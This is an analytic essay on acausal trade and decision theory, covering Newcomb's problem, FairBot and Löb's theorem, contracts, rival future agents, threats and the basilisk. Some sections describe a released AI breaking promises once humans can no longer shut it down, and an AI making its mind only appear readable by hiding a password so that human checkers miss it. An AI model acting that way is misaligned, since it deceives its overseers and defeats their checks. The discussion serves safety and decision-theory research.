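Some people prefer to classify trades by how the parties learn about each other, rather than as "causal" or "acausal". In an *interaction-based trade*, the parties meet to agree on terms and later check that each has delivered. In an *information-based trade*, evidence replaces one or both of those steps. For example, a historian might discover that an ancient people gave $50 to charity whenever someone left an apple at a certain shrine, and that their descendants probably keep up the custom. She has never met the descendants and will never find out whether they paid, but leaving an apple could still be a good bet.

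Described this way, trade without contact looks like any other decision under uncertainty, in which people offer less when the evidence is weaker. In this example, though, one direction of the trade is ordinary, because the descendants can see whether there is an apple at the shrine and the apple causes their donation.

In a trade that is acausal in both directions, the descendants would never check whether the historian left an apple. They would donate because they predicted that she would. She could then skip the apple and still get the donation, unless their prediction somehow depended on what she actually does. Many people who accept the one-way case don't accept this one. Meeting afterwards doesn't necessarily remove the difficulty. A reader of *"Fully" acausal trade* argued that the same thing happens whether your copy is in the next room or the next universe.

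The running example is acausal in at most one direction, from the later party's decision to repay back to the earlier party's decision to help. The exchange can be information-based whether or not that connection exists. The historian may have excellent evidence that most peoples of this kind keep up their customs, or she may be able to work out what these particular descendants will do. Her trade is information-based in both cases, but only in the second do the descendants get apples because they themselves will repay.

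## The case that the later party should repay

Once the later party has the 100, repaying costs it 20 and cannot bring about help that has already arrived. People who think it should repay anyway rely on three premises:

1. The earlier party helps only if she predicts that the later party will repay.
2. Her prediction depends on the later party's policy, so she is much more likely to help a party whose policy is to repay than one whose policy is to keep everything.
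3. A rational agent follows whichever policy works out best on average, even in situations where following it costs something and brings nothing back.

If all three are true, the later party should repay. Suppose the earlier party would help 90 percent of later parties whose policy is to repay and 10 percent of those whose policy is to keep everything. The repayers average 72. The keepers average 10 because nine in ten of them get nothing, even though a keeper who gets help ends up with 100, more than any repayer has.

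Only the later party has to reason in an unusual way. The earlier party can follow causal decision theory, as with any other bet on repayment. She has to believe that the later party accepts the argument, or will repay for some other reason, but she doesn't have to accept the argument herself.

### Binding oneself in advance

Philosophers have mostly argued about policies and acts through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both. People who take only box B average $990,000, and people who take both average $11,000. But the contents are fixed before the agent chooses,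 so taking both adds $1,000 whatever box B contains.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend taking only box B by asking which contracts a follower of causal decision theory would sign beforehand. Before the prediction, she would gladly sign a binding contract to take only box B, because signing would make the predictor more likely to fill it. She would refuse a contract not to smoke in the lesion case, because signing would not affect whether she has the lesion. So even by her own standards, the predictor's behaviour depends on her future choice in a way that the lesion does not. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she should take only box B whether or not anyone offers her the contract.

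The usual reply is that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Anyone can invent a puzzle that rewards a silly rule, such as always choosing the alphabetically first option, and nobody would adopt the rule for that reason. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, however she reaches her decision. Likewise, the earlier party cares whether she will be repaid, not why.

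This argument fits the later party less well than it fits the agent in Newcomb's problem. That agent existed before the prediction and could have committed herself then. The hitchhiker also existed before he was rescued, and in the desert he would have welcomed any way to commit himself to paying. A later party that came into existence after the help arrived never had such a chance. It can only ask what it would have committed to if it had existed earlier, and it is less obvious why the answer should bind it.

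### Controlling what one cannot cause

One philosopher has tried to show, without appealing to contracts, that people can control things they do not cause. His main case is a stricter version of the game between twins, played by a deterministic AI system and a perfect copy of it. The two are far apart and receive exactly the same inputs. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, and each wants money only for itself.

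Whatever the system does, the copy does too. If the system writes a sentence on its whiteboard, the same sentence appears on the whiteboard in the copy's room. Causal decision theory ignores this. Suppose the system starts out thinking that the copy is 1 percent likely to send the money. If the system follows the theory, it holds that probability fixed, values taking the $1,000 at $11,000 and sending the million at $10,000, and so takes the $1,000. But it knows that it will end up with $1,000,000 if it sends the money and only $1,000 if it doesn't. The philosopher rejects causal decision theory because it compares amounts that the agent has no reason to expect.

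He extends the point to the past. Suppose an engineer stores the system's state on Monday and the system makes its choice on Friday. If somebody runs the stored state with Friday's inputs, it makes the same choice. On Friday the system can't alter Monday's file, but it can settle what that file was always going to produce. The philosopher thinks this is no stranger than ordinary choice in a deterministic world, where earlier events have already fixed the future.

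An earlier party who ran an exact copy of the later party before deciding whether to help would be relying on a file of this kind. The later party could then say, without claiming to change anything, that its decision to repay settles what she saw. But the copy would need the right inputs. The philosopher notes that if a light tells one twin that the other has already chosen, the twin who sees it might start reasoning differently, and their choices could then fail to match. The later party is like the twin who sees the light, because it knows that the help has arrived. The earlier party therefore has to predict how the later party will reason once it knows this.

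Soares argues in *Notes on "Can you control the past"* that the earlier party may not need to predict everything else about the later party. He imagines a predictor who cannot work out what you would draw but can work out whether you would take one box or two. The predictor's head contains no copy of your whole personality, though it may contain a copy of how you handle that one simple problem. Soares therefore attributes the control to his decision procedure, not to himself as a whole person. He adds that someone can keep the rest of her personality out of a decision by reducing it to a simple, abstract problem. A later party that wants to have been predictable therefore has a reason to decide about repayment by a simple rule, because an earlier party is much less likely to have foreseen a decision that also depends on the weather and the helper's taste in music.

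The philosopher is more cautious about real life than his example of the twins might suggest. Someone might vote in the hope that other people's choices mirror hers, but the more her reasons depend on unusual decision theory, the fewer voters share them. He also imagines reading about prison camps in the First World War and hoping that the guards were kind. People today may be similar enough to those guards that being kind now is slight evidence that the guards were kind, but he wonders whether anyone who acts on this has lost their mind. He advises against doing things that look stupid by ordinary standards, and he suspects that attempts to bargain with distant parts of the universe, based on today's understanding, would look misguided in hindsight.

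Good news about the past is not always a reason to act, either. Suppose that each year a reliable predictor finds out whether your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. She writes to you asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: she foresees that you will pay, or you have termites. Once the letter arrives, paying would be excellent news, because it would mean you have no termites. Suppose also that 1 percent of houses have termites in any year. People who would pay get the letter in 99 years out of 100 and lose $990 a year on average. People who would refuse get it one year in 100 and lose nothing to the predictor. Both groups have termites equally often, because a policy of paying only affects how often the letter comes. The later party has a reason to repay only if its policy affects how often it gets help.

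### Proofs in place of simulations

A later party with good records can look up who helped it. Without records, it has to work out whether the earlier party helped. Suppose the earlier party helps only if the later party will repay, and the later party repays only if the earlier party helped. If each simulates the other to find out, the earlier party's simulation of the later party contains a simulation of the earlier party, which contains another simulation of the later party, and so on, so neither ever finishes.

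Reasoning about a program can take much less work than running it. For example, you can prove that any two odd numbers add up to an even number without adding any pair. Similarly, each party can write an argument about how the other reasons, including how the other reasons about it, without carrying out all the reasoning the argument describes.

Critch (2016) showed how this works for computer programs with limited resources. His example is FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma once against another program whose code it can read. FairBot searches through every proof up to a certain length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, one might expect each program to wait for the other and both to end up defecting. In fact, if the length limit is high enough, both cooperate.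 The reasoning goes like this:

1. If there is a short enough proof that both programs cooperate, each program will find it, and both will cooperate. Anyone can confirm this by reading the code.
2. Logicians can construct a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "If S is provable, both programs cooperate."
3. Suppose S is provable. Its proof can be checked step by step, so it is also provable that S is provable. Combining this with S itself gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
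4. By step 1, the programs then do cooperate. So if S is provable, both programs cooperate.
5. That is exactly what S states, so steps 2 to 4 are a proof of S.
6. S is therefore provable, and by step 4 both programs cooperate.

The whole list is itself a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program finds a formal version of it and cooperates.

The logician Martin Löb had proved the general theorem behind this in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch proved a version with limits and showed that the necessary proof fits within them once they are high enough. Tennenholtz in 2004 and Fortnow in 2009 had found ways for programs to cooperate by checking whether their code was the same, but a trivial difference in the code can end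 that cooperation. Programs that search for proofs can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its proof system proves only true things.

The same reasoning applies to the version of the running example without records. The earlier party helps if she finds a proof that the later party repays, and the later party repays if it finds a proof that she helps. If there is a proof that she helps and it repays, each party finds the proof it needs, so she does help and it does repay. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The earlier party gains 10 and the later party gains 80, although neither has observed the other.

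James Payor found a newer route to cooperation that doesn't need the self-referring sentence. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains it with a group of people. Call the group trustworthy if it will cooperate whenever it has verified that it will. Suppose its members cooperate if they can verify that the group is trustworthy. A group that cooperates is automatically trustworthy, so if the members verify that they will cooperate, they can also verify that the group is trustworthy, and by their own rule they then cooperate. Verified cooperation therefore leads to cooperation, so the group is trustworthy. The members can follow this reasoning too, so they verify that the group is trustworthy, and they cooperate. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* estimates that this approach is about three times as efficient as the older one, judged by the length and complexity of the proofs.

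Proofs of this kind are hard to adapt to uncertainty. *Comparing Payor & Löb* calls cooperation based on Löb's theorem "very fragile". Two agents may fail to cooperate because one uses a slightly stronger proof system, even though both are confident that both systems are sound. Payor's approach looks easier to extend to probabilities. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* proves one such extension, though its author was not yet convinced that its assumptions are reasonable.

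People who write programs for these games often use something much cruder. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, recalls a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs could read each other's code. Many entrants searched the other program for text they took to mean "I will cooperate with you", and cooperated if they found it. Filan doubts that this makes sense if you think hard about it (a program could include the text and defect anyway), but he thinks it can be better than nothing when computing power is limited.

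FairBot's results depend on each side being able to read the other's code. An earlier party can apply these results directly if it has the later party's program or a short list of likely ones. Most people who might help a future agent have neither, but they can still learn from Critch's work that two parties who reason about each other do not necessarily get stuck in a loop.

### A contract that both sides follow

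Some writers think this should be called coordination rather than trade, because agents at different places or times each carry out their part of a shared policy. A single person already does this when she saves in her thirties for a pension she will draw in her seventies. This raises the question of how agents who have never met could come to share a policy in the same way.

The proposed answer is a *contract*, here meaning a small piece of reasoning that each party allows to guide part of its behaviour. Laws, social norms and moral principles work rather like this, guiding part of many people's behaviour in the same way. The parties accept the contract before they know what it will require of them, then use it to work out what each should do in its own situation. They don't have to model each other in detail, because both use the same reasoning, and its result does not depend on who works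 it out or when.

In the running example, the contract might be a single rule: help when the benefit is ten times the cost, and give helpers a fifth of the benefit. An earlier party can work out today that the rule requires someone who has received 100 to pay 20, and the rule will still require this when the later party consults it. Working out the payment is much easier than predicting every thought of an agent who does not exist yet.

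A sceptic asked how anyone could know that a large, messy agent would follow the contract "instead of laughing at you when you waste resources" on it. In ordinary dealings, people can check each other's behaviour at every stage and stop if something goes wrong, but here there is nothing to check. A defender of contracts replied that each party should do its part and leave it to the contract's terms to deal with who else follows it. Those terms might, for example, require people to contribute only if enough others of their kind can be expected to do so. A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* made a similar point by comparing this to an assurance contract, in which donors promise to pay only if enough others sign. Signing one is easier than giving money unconditionally, and if everyone signs, the project gets its funding.

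The reply does not really answer the objection in this case. An assurance contract protects donors because somebody counts the signatures before taking their money, but here the earlier party has to spend her 10 before the later party exists to sign anything. Once the later party exists, it knows it is the side that would repay, so accepting the contract means giving up 20 for certain. A contract makes it easier to predict what a party that follows it will do, but does not settle whether a party that already has what it wants should follow it.

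### How much each premise has to carry

The argument assumes that the earlier party helps only if she predicts repayment, but many people would help anyway. Parents help children who may never pay them back, and some people plant trees for strangers. The argument still holds if many helpers are like this. Suppose that help is worth 100 to the later party and repayment takes 20 of that. Of 100 possible helpers, 30 would help in any case and 70 would help only if they predicted repayment, and their predictions are always right. A later party that repays everyone who helps averages 80 per possible helper, while one that keeps everything averages 30. Keeping everything is better only if more than 80 of the 100 would help regardless.

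This calculation also shows that the argument has little to do with gratitude. If the later party could tell the two kinds of helper apart, it would do best to repay only the 70 who would otherwise have refused, and give nothing to those who helped out of kindness. This would raise its average to 86. Most people would find this a strange way to treat benefactors, but someone who wants to reward the kind helpers too needs a moral reason in addition to the argument from policy.

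The argument assumes that her prediction depends on the later party's policy, which is true only in some cases. Proofs, simple rules and shared contracts can help make it true. They work best when the later party is a program whose code is available, and worst when it is a distant successor about whom people can only generalise.

The argument depends most on the premise that a rational agent follows the best policy. A causal decision theorist can accept every claim about the earlier party and her predictions and still keep the 20, reasoning that repaying now would bring no benefit. We also cannot assume that any sufficiently capable agent will choose policies instead of acts, since researchers who have worked on updateless choice do not think anyone yet has a satisfactory way to implement it.

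People who accept the premise also face a difficulty, because which policy is best depends on the point of view from which it is judged. The later party therefore has to decide how much of what it knows to set aside. The philosopher who argued from the twins raises this as a problem for all theories of this kind. The right point of view may be one that nobody has ever occupied, and he does not know how to choose it.

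The advice can reverse depending on which possible predecessors the later party considers. Suppose its actual predecessors help 90 percent of parties that would repay and 10 percent of those that would not, which favors repaying. They might just as easily have helped 90 percent of parties that would never pay anybody and only 10 percent of the rest, which favors never paying.

| What the later party takes into account | Repaying | Never paying |
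|---|---|---|
| Everything, including that it has the help | 80 | 100 |
| What its predecessors were like, but not whether they helped | 72 | 10 |
| Neither of these | 41 | 50 |

In the last row, a party that would repay ordinary helpers averages 72 if its predecessors are ordinary and 10 if they are purists, while a party that would never repay averages 10 with ordinary predecessors and 90 with purists. The later party should repay only if it sets aside the fact that it has been helped but still takes into account which kind of predecessors it had. That seems a natural place to draw the line, and the hitchhiker draws it there when he imagines himself back in the desert. But he remembers the desert, and the later party has no such memory to use in deciding how much of its knowledge to set aside.

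## The case that no such bargain can be struck

A future agent can understand the whole argument for reciprocating and still not do so. Critics of the bargain also doubt that anyone today could recognise a future agent that would reciprocate. They add that other possible future agents may want the opposite of what this one wants, and that acting on the same reasoning would reward blackmail. Some of these objections rule out the bargain where they hold, while others only reduce what the parties can gain from it.

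### Payment buys nothing

A causal reasoner that has already been helped keeps the 20, so an earlier party who foresees this does not help. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the point to AI in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on their website If Anyone Builds It. In their example, a young AI that people could still shut down promises them a large share of the universe's resources if they let it grow into a superintelligence. Once it has grown, nobody can punish it for breaking its word.

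People sometimes keep promises in that position because they have a sense of honour. Yudkowsky and Soares trace this to reputation. Our ancestors dealt repeatedly with the same partners, and natural selection could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than an instinct that operates only when reputation is at stake. They doubt that training an AI would produce the same general dislike. They also note that honour often fails when one side is much stronger, as when European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist. If the later party is human, the earlier one may reasonably count on some honour, but she is then relying on an ordinary present expectation about how people behave.

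The usual reply is that the later party should commit itself beforehand. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, examined when a causal reasoner would do this. In their example, an agent will be copied and then play the prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the agent can rewrite its own decision procedure before the copying, it makes itself cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too. If it can only do so after the copying, it does not rewrite itself, because it regards the copy's choice as independent of its own. In general, a causal reasoner that can rewrite itself will do well in problems of this kind that begin after the rewrite and badly in those that began before it.

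A later agent that reasons causally might commit, on its first day, to repaying everyone who helps it from then on. But it would not commit to repaying people who helped before it existed, and the proposed bargain is with those people.

Its makers could instead build the commitment into it. *Honorable AI* proposes creating an AI that keeps its promises even in extreme situations, then offering it a deal. The AI would promise to destroy all attempts at human-level AI for 1,000 years and then to split the universe with humanity. If this worked, people could trust the AI because of how they had built it, so the trade would be causal. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such a commitment would last, since few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four, and a mature AI might view its early promises the same way.

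The objection is decisive against a later party that follows causal decision theory and has no ordinary reason to repay. It does not apply to one that follows the best policy, because such a party never expected to gain anything by paying now. A policy of repaying does better on average, but *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* rejects the inference that its followers will therefore prosper and be numerous among later parties. A theory may recommend the best choices by its own standard without its followers ending up with more resources. For example, among later parties that have already received help, the ones that keep everything end up richer.

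### Telling a repayer from a defaulter

Soares expects that even an AI following functional decision theory would give people nothing. He thinks many readers mistake the theory for a kind of friendliness. Agents that follow it take one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor responds to what they will do. They take both boxes if whoever filled them wasn't trying to predict anything, and they defect in a one-round prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

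He imagines a person with the only key to a box that holds an AI whose sole goal is to make paperclips. She studies its code, does not fully understand it, and guesses that there is a 50 percent chance it would give her half the universe in return for its freedom. Her expected share is a quarter of the universe, which is more than she expects from the next AI built, so she lets it out. Much later, the AI considers whether she would have kept it locked up if it had been going to betray her. She would still have released it, because she could not have told the difference. The AI therefore loses nothing by keeping the whole universe, and it can make twice as many paperclips as it could with half.

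If she could tell the difference, the AI would have a reason to make its mind easy to read, but an even stronger reason to make it *seem* easy to read. Soares suggests that it might hide a password in an obscure corner of its mind and cooperate only with agents able to find it. Another superintelligence would find the password and get a fair deal, but a human who decided that she understood the AI well enough, apart from a few obscure corners, would miss the password and not get a fair deal.

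If Anyone Builds It compares such an AI to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman asks $8,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay only if she is more than 80 percent sure that the car works. She can't safely estimate that chance from the share of working cars on the lot, because the salesman can see that she knows nothing about cars and will bring out a broken one. Forecasts of repayment have the same problem. If 60 percent of later parties repay somebody, it doesn't follow that 60 percent would repay a person who can't tell which of them are honest.

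One reply from critics is that a later party might repay even gullible helpers if better-informed partners cared how it treated them. Soares accepts that this is possible, since an agent would cooperate with rocks if 90 percent of the opponents it expected to meet would cooperate only with agents that did so. He doubts that many such opponents exist, or that they could offer an AI enough to make up for half a universe.

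Another reply, from Soares, is that anyone able to verify that an AI will keep a bargain, and that the bargain is good for humanity, could more easily build an AI that does the same good things without a bargain. One reader answered that checking part of a program may be easier than writing the whole program. If so, there could be a period when people can recognise a trustworthy AI but can't yet make one. Soares does not rule this out, but he expects that people who understood minds that well could solve most of the problem of building a good one.

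The two sides have disagreed most about the reply that the AI might give people a small share of its resources. One researcher accepted the argument about half the universe but thought an AI was fairly likely to devote between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources to what people want. Soares considers a single star system, roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. An AI would have a reason to give it up if there were even a 10⁻²⁴ chance that its release had depended on its later generosity. Soares thinks the AI could become sure enough to refuse by studying how people think and checking whether they had looked at the right part of its code. It would need to be about as sure as one can be that 80 fair coins will not all land heads.

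In the running example, lowering the payment helps only down to 10, because help costs the earlier party 10 and she needs at least that much back even if she is certain of getting it. By the sensitivity condition, a policy of paying 10 is worthwhile for the later party only if defaulters are less than 90 percent as likely to get help as repayers. If the earlier party helps 60 out of every 100 repayers, she has to help fewer than 54 out of every 100 defaulters. If she can't discriminate that well, the later party might still have reason to pay her 1 or 2, but the earlier party would lose money by helping.

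Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) proposes a different deal, in which people who keep control of the future would test AIs in simulations and reward the ones that leave humans unharmed. They would not have to read an AI's mind, because they could watch what it did. In the running example, however, an earlier party has to help before there is any behaviour to watch.

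No bargain is possible if today's help does not depend at all on what the later party would do, even if that party accepts every step of the argument for reciprocating. If the help depends slightly on what the later party would do, that party has reason to give a little in return.

### Rival later parties

Pascal argued that people should believe in God because they would give up little and the possible reward is infinite. The *many-gods objection* is that other possible gods might reward different beliefs, or punish that one. Trade with future agents faces a similar problem. Someone might drain a marsh for the sake of future farmers, but the people who end up living then might love marshes and reward everyone who left them alone.

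Suppose the farmers would pay 20 to whoever drained the marsh, and the marsh lovers would pay 20 to whoever could have drained it and did not. Draining costs 10. If the farmers are 70 percent likely to exist and pay, and the marsh lovers 30 percent, draining brings in 4 on average after costs and leaving the marsh alone brings in 6. Draining would have been a good bet if only the farmers might pay, but since the marsh lovers might too, it is the better choice only if the farmers' chance of paying exceeds theirs by more than 50 percentage points.

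The rivals cancel out completely only if the earlier party has no idea which of them is more likely. That may be true of gods, and perhaps of minds in other universes. But a later party comes out of the earlier party's own world, and the earlier party usually knows something about that world, such as whether the district is filling up with farmers.

She can also choose help that many possible later parties would want. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, each with a 0.1 percent chance of existing, and each certain to pay 20 for a project it wants if it exists. A project that only one of them wants returns 0.02 on average. A project that 700 of them want, such as well-kept records or clean groundwater, returns 14 on average.

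In Armstrong's model of agents in separate rooms, the gains from trade depend heavily on the number of compatible partners. In a basic version, each agent gives up half a unit of what it wants for every other agent it serves, and each agent it serves gains one unit. An agent with 100 partners gains 50 on balance, and an agent with 10 gains 5. The total gain falls faster, from 5,050 with 101 agents to 55 with 11, because there are fewer agents and each gains less. The drop is even steeper if large groups could have found projects that served several members at once.

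Armstrong lists many things that could keep such a network small. Some agents may be so unusual that nobody thinks of them. Others may have conflicting wishes or different ideas of a fair split. Some agents' makers may have deliberately prevented them from trading.

His *Acausal trade barriers* shows how makers might do that. Clippy wants paperclips and Stapley wants staples. If both cooperate, Clippy makes ten staples and Stapley makes ten paperclips. If both defect, Clippy makes one paperclip and Stapley makes one staple. Ordinarily they would do better to cooperate. But suppose Clippy's makers have built it to care only about the difference its own existence makes: the expected number of paperclips given that it exists, minus the number expected if some very unlikely accident had prevented it from existing. Stapley's makers have done the same with staples. Stapley cannot tell whether Clippy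 exists, so if Stapley cooperates, it makes ten paperclips either way, and Clippy scores ten minus ten, or zero. If both defect, Clippy makes one paperclip that would not otherwise have existed and scores one. The same goes for Stapley, so both defect.

A later party built like Clippy would have no reason to repay someone who helped before knowing whether it would ever exist. She would have helped even if that party had never existed, so the party counts her help as worth nothing and the repayment as a loss of 20.

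If all possible agents accepted a deal as though none of them existed yet, they would all pursue a single combined goal and would no longer be rivals. Armstrong considers this possible but sees several difficulties. The agents would have to agree on how likely each of them was to exist and exclude agents that could not exist. An agent that already exists may also gain nothing from the deal when it accepts.

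He expected his study of acausal trade to turn up subtle theoretical points, but he found mostly practical problems. He thinks a lot of trade could still happen despite these problems if the number of possible agents is large enough. But the partners exist only in the trader's head, which leaves plenty of room for bias. Rival later parties are therefore a reason to discount any one partner heavily, but they do not show that trade with a well-evidenced partner is impossible.

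### Threats

If a later party can attract help with a policy of rewarding helpers, it might also do so with one of punishing everyone else. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko described a future AI that is otherwise benevolent but punishes people who knew it might exist and did not work to create it. This became known as *Roko's basilisk*, after the mythical creature that kills with a look. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic from the site for five years. He did not accept the argument, but he worried that some version of it might work, and one reader had reportedly been having nightmares about it. By a later account, Roko had meant it as a reason not to build such an AI.

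Yudkowsky answered that the AI would gain nothing by punishing people once it existed, and that people do not know enough about a future AI for it to blackmail them in this way. Other users imagined a rival AI devoted to stopping the first. All these replies resemble objections to acausal trade. Someone who believes that a later party would repay help it has already received cannot dismiss the basilisk merely because the punishment would come too late to change anything.

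The later party can even lose less by carrying out a threat than by keeping a promise. Suppose 30 percent of people would help it anyway, and it loses 5 each time it punishes someone who refuses. A policy of repaying helpers is worthwhile only if it raises the share who help above 37.5 percent, because the later party has to repay all of them. A policy of punishing only has to raise that share above 33.3 percent, because the later party punishes only the people who refuse.

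People who accept acausal trade mostly answer that a rational agent ignores threats. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate why with a wealthy AI that trades shares. A researcher who can predict the AI perfectly from its source code has written a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million, and the AI can stop it by paying him $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the AI will pay. A causal reasoner pays once the virus is out, because that is cheaper, so he releases it. An AI with a policy of refusing never faces the demand. For the same reason, if nobody gives in to the basilisk, the later party loses 5 each time it punishes someone and gets no extra help from having the policy.

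In their harder version, *retro-blackmail*, the researcher has a copy of the AI's original code. The AI learns of this and can rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. A causal reasoner still does not commit itself to refusing. It reasons that he is studying the old code, which it can no longer affect, and that it will want to be free to pay if he releases the virus. It might even give up as much as $49 million to avoid being made into an agent that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory on which the AI would recognise that the old code will reach the same conclusion as it does, but they had no fully satisfactory way to formalise this. A later party that reasons causally likewise treats the decisions of anyone who studied its code before it existed as beyond its influence, so it gives nothing to the helper and pays the blackmailer.

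Ignoring threats deters only agents who would not bother to threaten someone who ignores them. Suppose 100 agents could threaten the earlier party, who loses 10 each time she gives in and 30 each time she is punished. Ten of them would punish any refusal, whether or not the threat had any chance of working. If she is known to give in, all 100 threaten her and she loses 1,000, but if she is known to refuse, only those ten punish her and she loses 300. Refusing is the better policy unless more than a third of the agents would punish her regardless. It can still end badly. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that the best strategy given what an agent knows beforehand may not turn out to be the best one.

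She also needs a way to tell threats from offers. Matolcsi regards his simulations as an offer, because most AIs would be glad he had run them, and even those that refused to cooperate could expect to be given a server to live on. By contrast, the victim of the virus would have been better off if nobody had thought of it.

By this test, an earlier party who says "repay me or I won't help" is making an offer if she would not have helped without repayment, because the later party gains 80 from dealing with her. If she would have helped for nothing and refuses only to get the 20, she is making a threat, and a later party that ignores threats will not pay her.

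## Later agents whose existence and values are decided today

Someone who builds a later agent can make it want to repay her. Suppose the agent enjoys repaying her, and that enjoyment is worth 25 to it. Once she has helped, the agent can keep its 100, or it can repay 20 and have 80 plus the 25 from enjoyment, for a total of 105. It therefore repays her even if it follows causal decision theory.

In this case she relies on *selection*, because she gets her 20 by picking an agent that wants to hand it over. The agent would be *trading* with her if it had no such wish but repaid her because she had helped only after predicting that it would. An agent that enjoys repaying isn't trading, because it gives up nothing on balance. It would also repay a maker who had never expected anything, which an agent that only trades has no reason to do.

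In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would have it follow causal decision theory and care what happens to others. A prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own stays silent without any unusual reasoning, and a blackmail victim with enough pride refuses to pay. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* objects that this replaces the problem instead of solving it, as if the chess computer Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov by redefining the opening position as a win. The objection matters to an agent that already exists without such values and has to decide what to do, but not to a builder who can choose the agent's values.

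The distinction is harder to draw if she chooses among designs by how they reason. Suppose none of ten candidate designs enjoys repaying, but she works out that one of them would repay anyway, and she builds that one. This could also count as selection, since she has picked a decision rule instead of a preference. But the agent still hands over 20 that it would rather keep, and it does so because its reasoning determined whether she built it. The agent is close to the hitchhiker's position, except that the nine rejected designs never exist.

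### Raising a child for one's old age

Some people have offered an everyday example of acausal trade in which a couple without a pension have a child because they expect it to support them when they are old. The support arrives decades after their decision, and the child could not have promised anything beforehand.

Others call this an investment. Parents teach their children to feel grateful, and grown children look after their parents in response to the past, not to shape it. Defenders of the example accept that the upbringing is causal but point out that the couple took the biggest step earlier, when they decided to conceive.

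However, the couple know nothing about this particular child when they conceive it. They rely on how children in their society usually behave, and would have conceived a child who was going to neglect them just as readily. In a strict culture they might later say that they feed and teach the child only because they can see that it will do its duty, which is more like Newcomb's problem. But few parents would refuse to raise a child because they expected it to neglect them. Suppose they raise 98 of every 100 children who would support them and 95 of every 100 who would not. With the payoffs of the running example, a policy of supporting one's parents is worth 78.4 to the child and a policy of neglecting them is worth 95. Children who support their parents mostly do it out of love, duty or fear of what the neighbours will think, which are the motives the parents were counting on.

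The child might still owe the support morally. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, defends the principle that someone who has justly benefited from another person's sacrifice should give some weight to that person's preferences. He restricts it to genuine sacrifices, because otherwise people could do favours in order to create obligations, which he calls moral blackmail. A company that trains an employee in the hope of profiting from her skills has made an investment, not a sacrifice, so the principle gives her no duty to consider its wishes. In another example, a grandmother gives up her hobbies to teach her granddaughter. This is a sacrifice if her aim is for the girl to be able to go to university, but not if her aim is for the girl to actually go.

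By this test, a couple who raise a child to get the child's support have made an investment, and so has an earlier party who spends 10 to get 20 back. The more clearly the earlier party is trading, the less she can appeal to this kind of gratitude.

### What an agent gains by existing

Schwarz argues against functional decision theory with a case called *Procreation*. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make your life miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that you would not exist. You would rather exist miserably than not at all, so under the theory you should have children.

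Some invented numbers make the reasoning easier to follow. Say that a life without children is worth 100 to you, a life with them 30, and never existing 0. Suppose your father was 90 percent likely to have a child if functional decision theory recommends it and 10 percent likely if it does not. Under functional decision theory, having children is worth 27 and not having them is worth 10. Under causal decision theory, your existence is already settled, so you compare 30 with 100 and stay childless. (A merely significant chance of not existing would not be enough here. The theory favours having children only if a recommendation against it would have cut your chance of existing by more than 70 percent.)

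Schwarz concludes that people who follow functional decision theory have a much worse life in this case than people who follow causal decision theory. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* replies that the two groups face different problems, because only the first group share their father's theory. It proposes a revised case, *Procreation\**, in which parent and child always follow the same theory. Suppose there are 100 possible children under each theory, and followers of causal decision theory have a child by accident 10 percent of the time.

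| Theory that parent and child share | Children who exist | Average among those who exist | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional decision theory | 90 | 30 | 27 |
| Causal decision theory | 10 | 100 | 10 |

Functional decision theory does better than causal decision theory only if the average includes children who were never born. In Schwarz's original case, it does worse whether or not they are included. A causal reasoner whose father followed functional decision theory has the same 90 percent chance of existing and a life worth 100, for an average of 90 when the unborn are included.

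Another reply, from a commenter on Schwarz's post, is that the father cannot have faced the same choice. The commenter argued that your existence gives you a reason to have children, but your father's existence did not depend on your decision in the same way. If it depended on his own father's reasoning, the same question arises about his father, and the first ancestor in the line had no such reason. Schwarz replied that he had only supposed you have *reason to believe* your father faced the same choice, and that he meant the case to involve uncertainty throughout. This avoids the contradiction, but the less sure you are that your father reasoned about the same problem, the less you can infer about his conclusion from your own.

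A builder who predicts what her agent will do avoids this difficulty. The father in Procreation predicts nothing, so his decision matches yours only if your problems match. The builder's problem can be quite different from the agent's, because she predicts how the agent would decide in its own situation. If she makes only agents that she expects to benefit her in return, an agent's policy affects its chance of existing, just as the hitchhiker's policy affects his chance of a ride.

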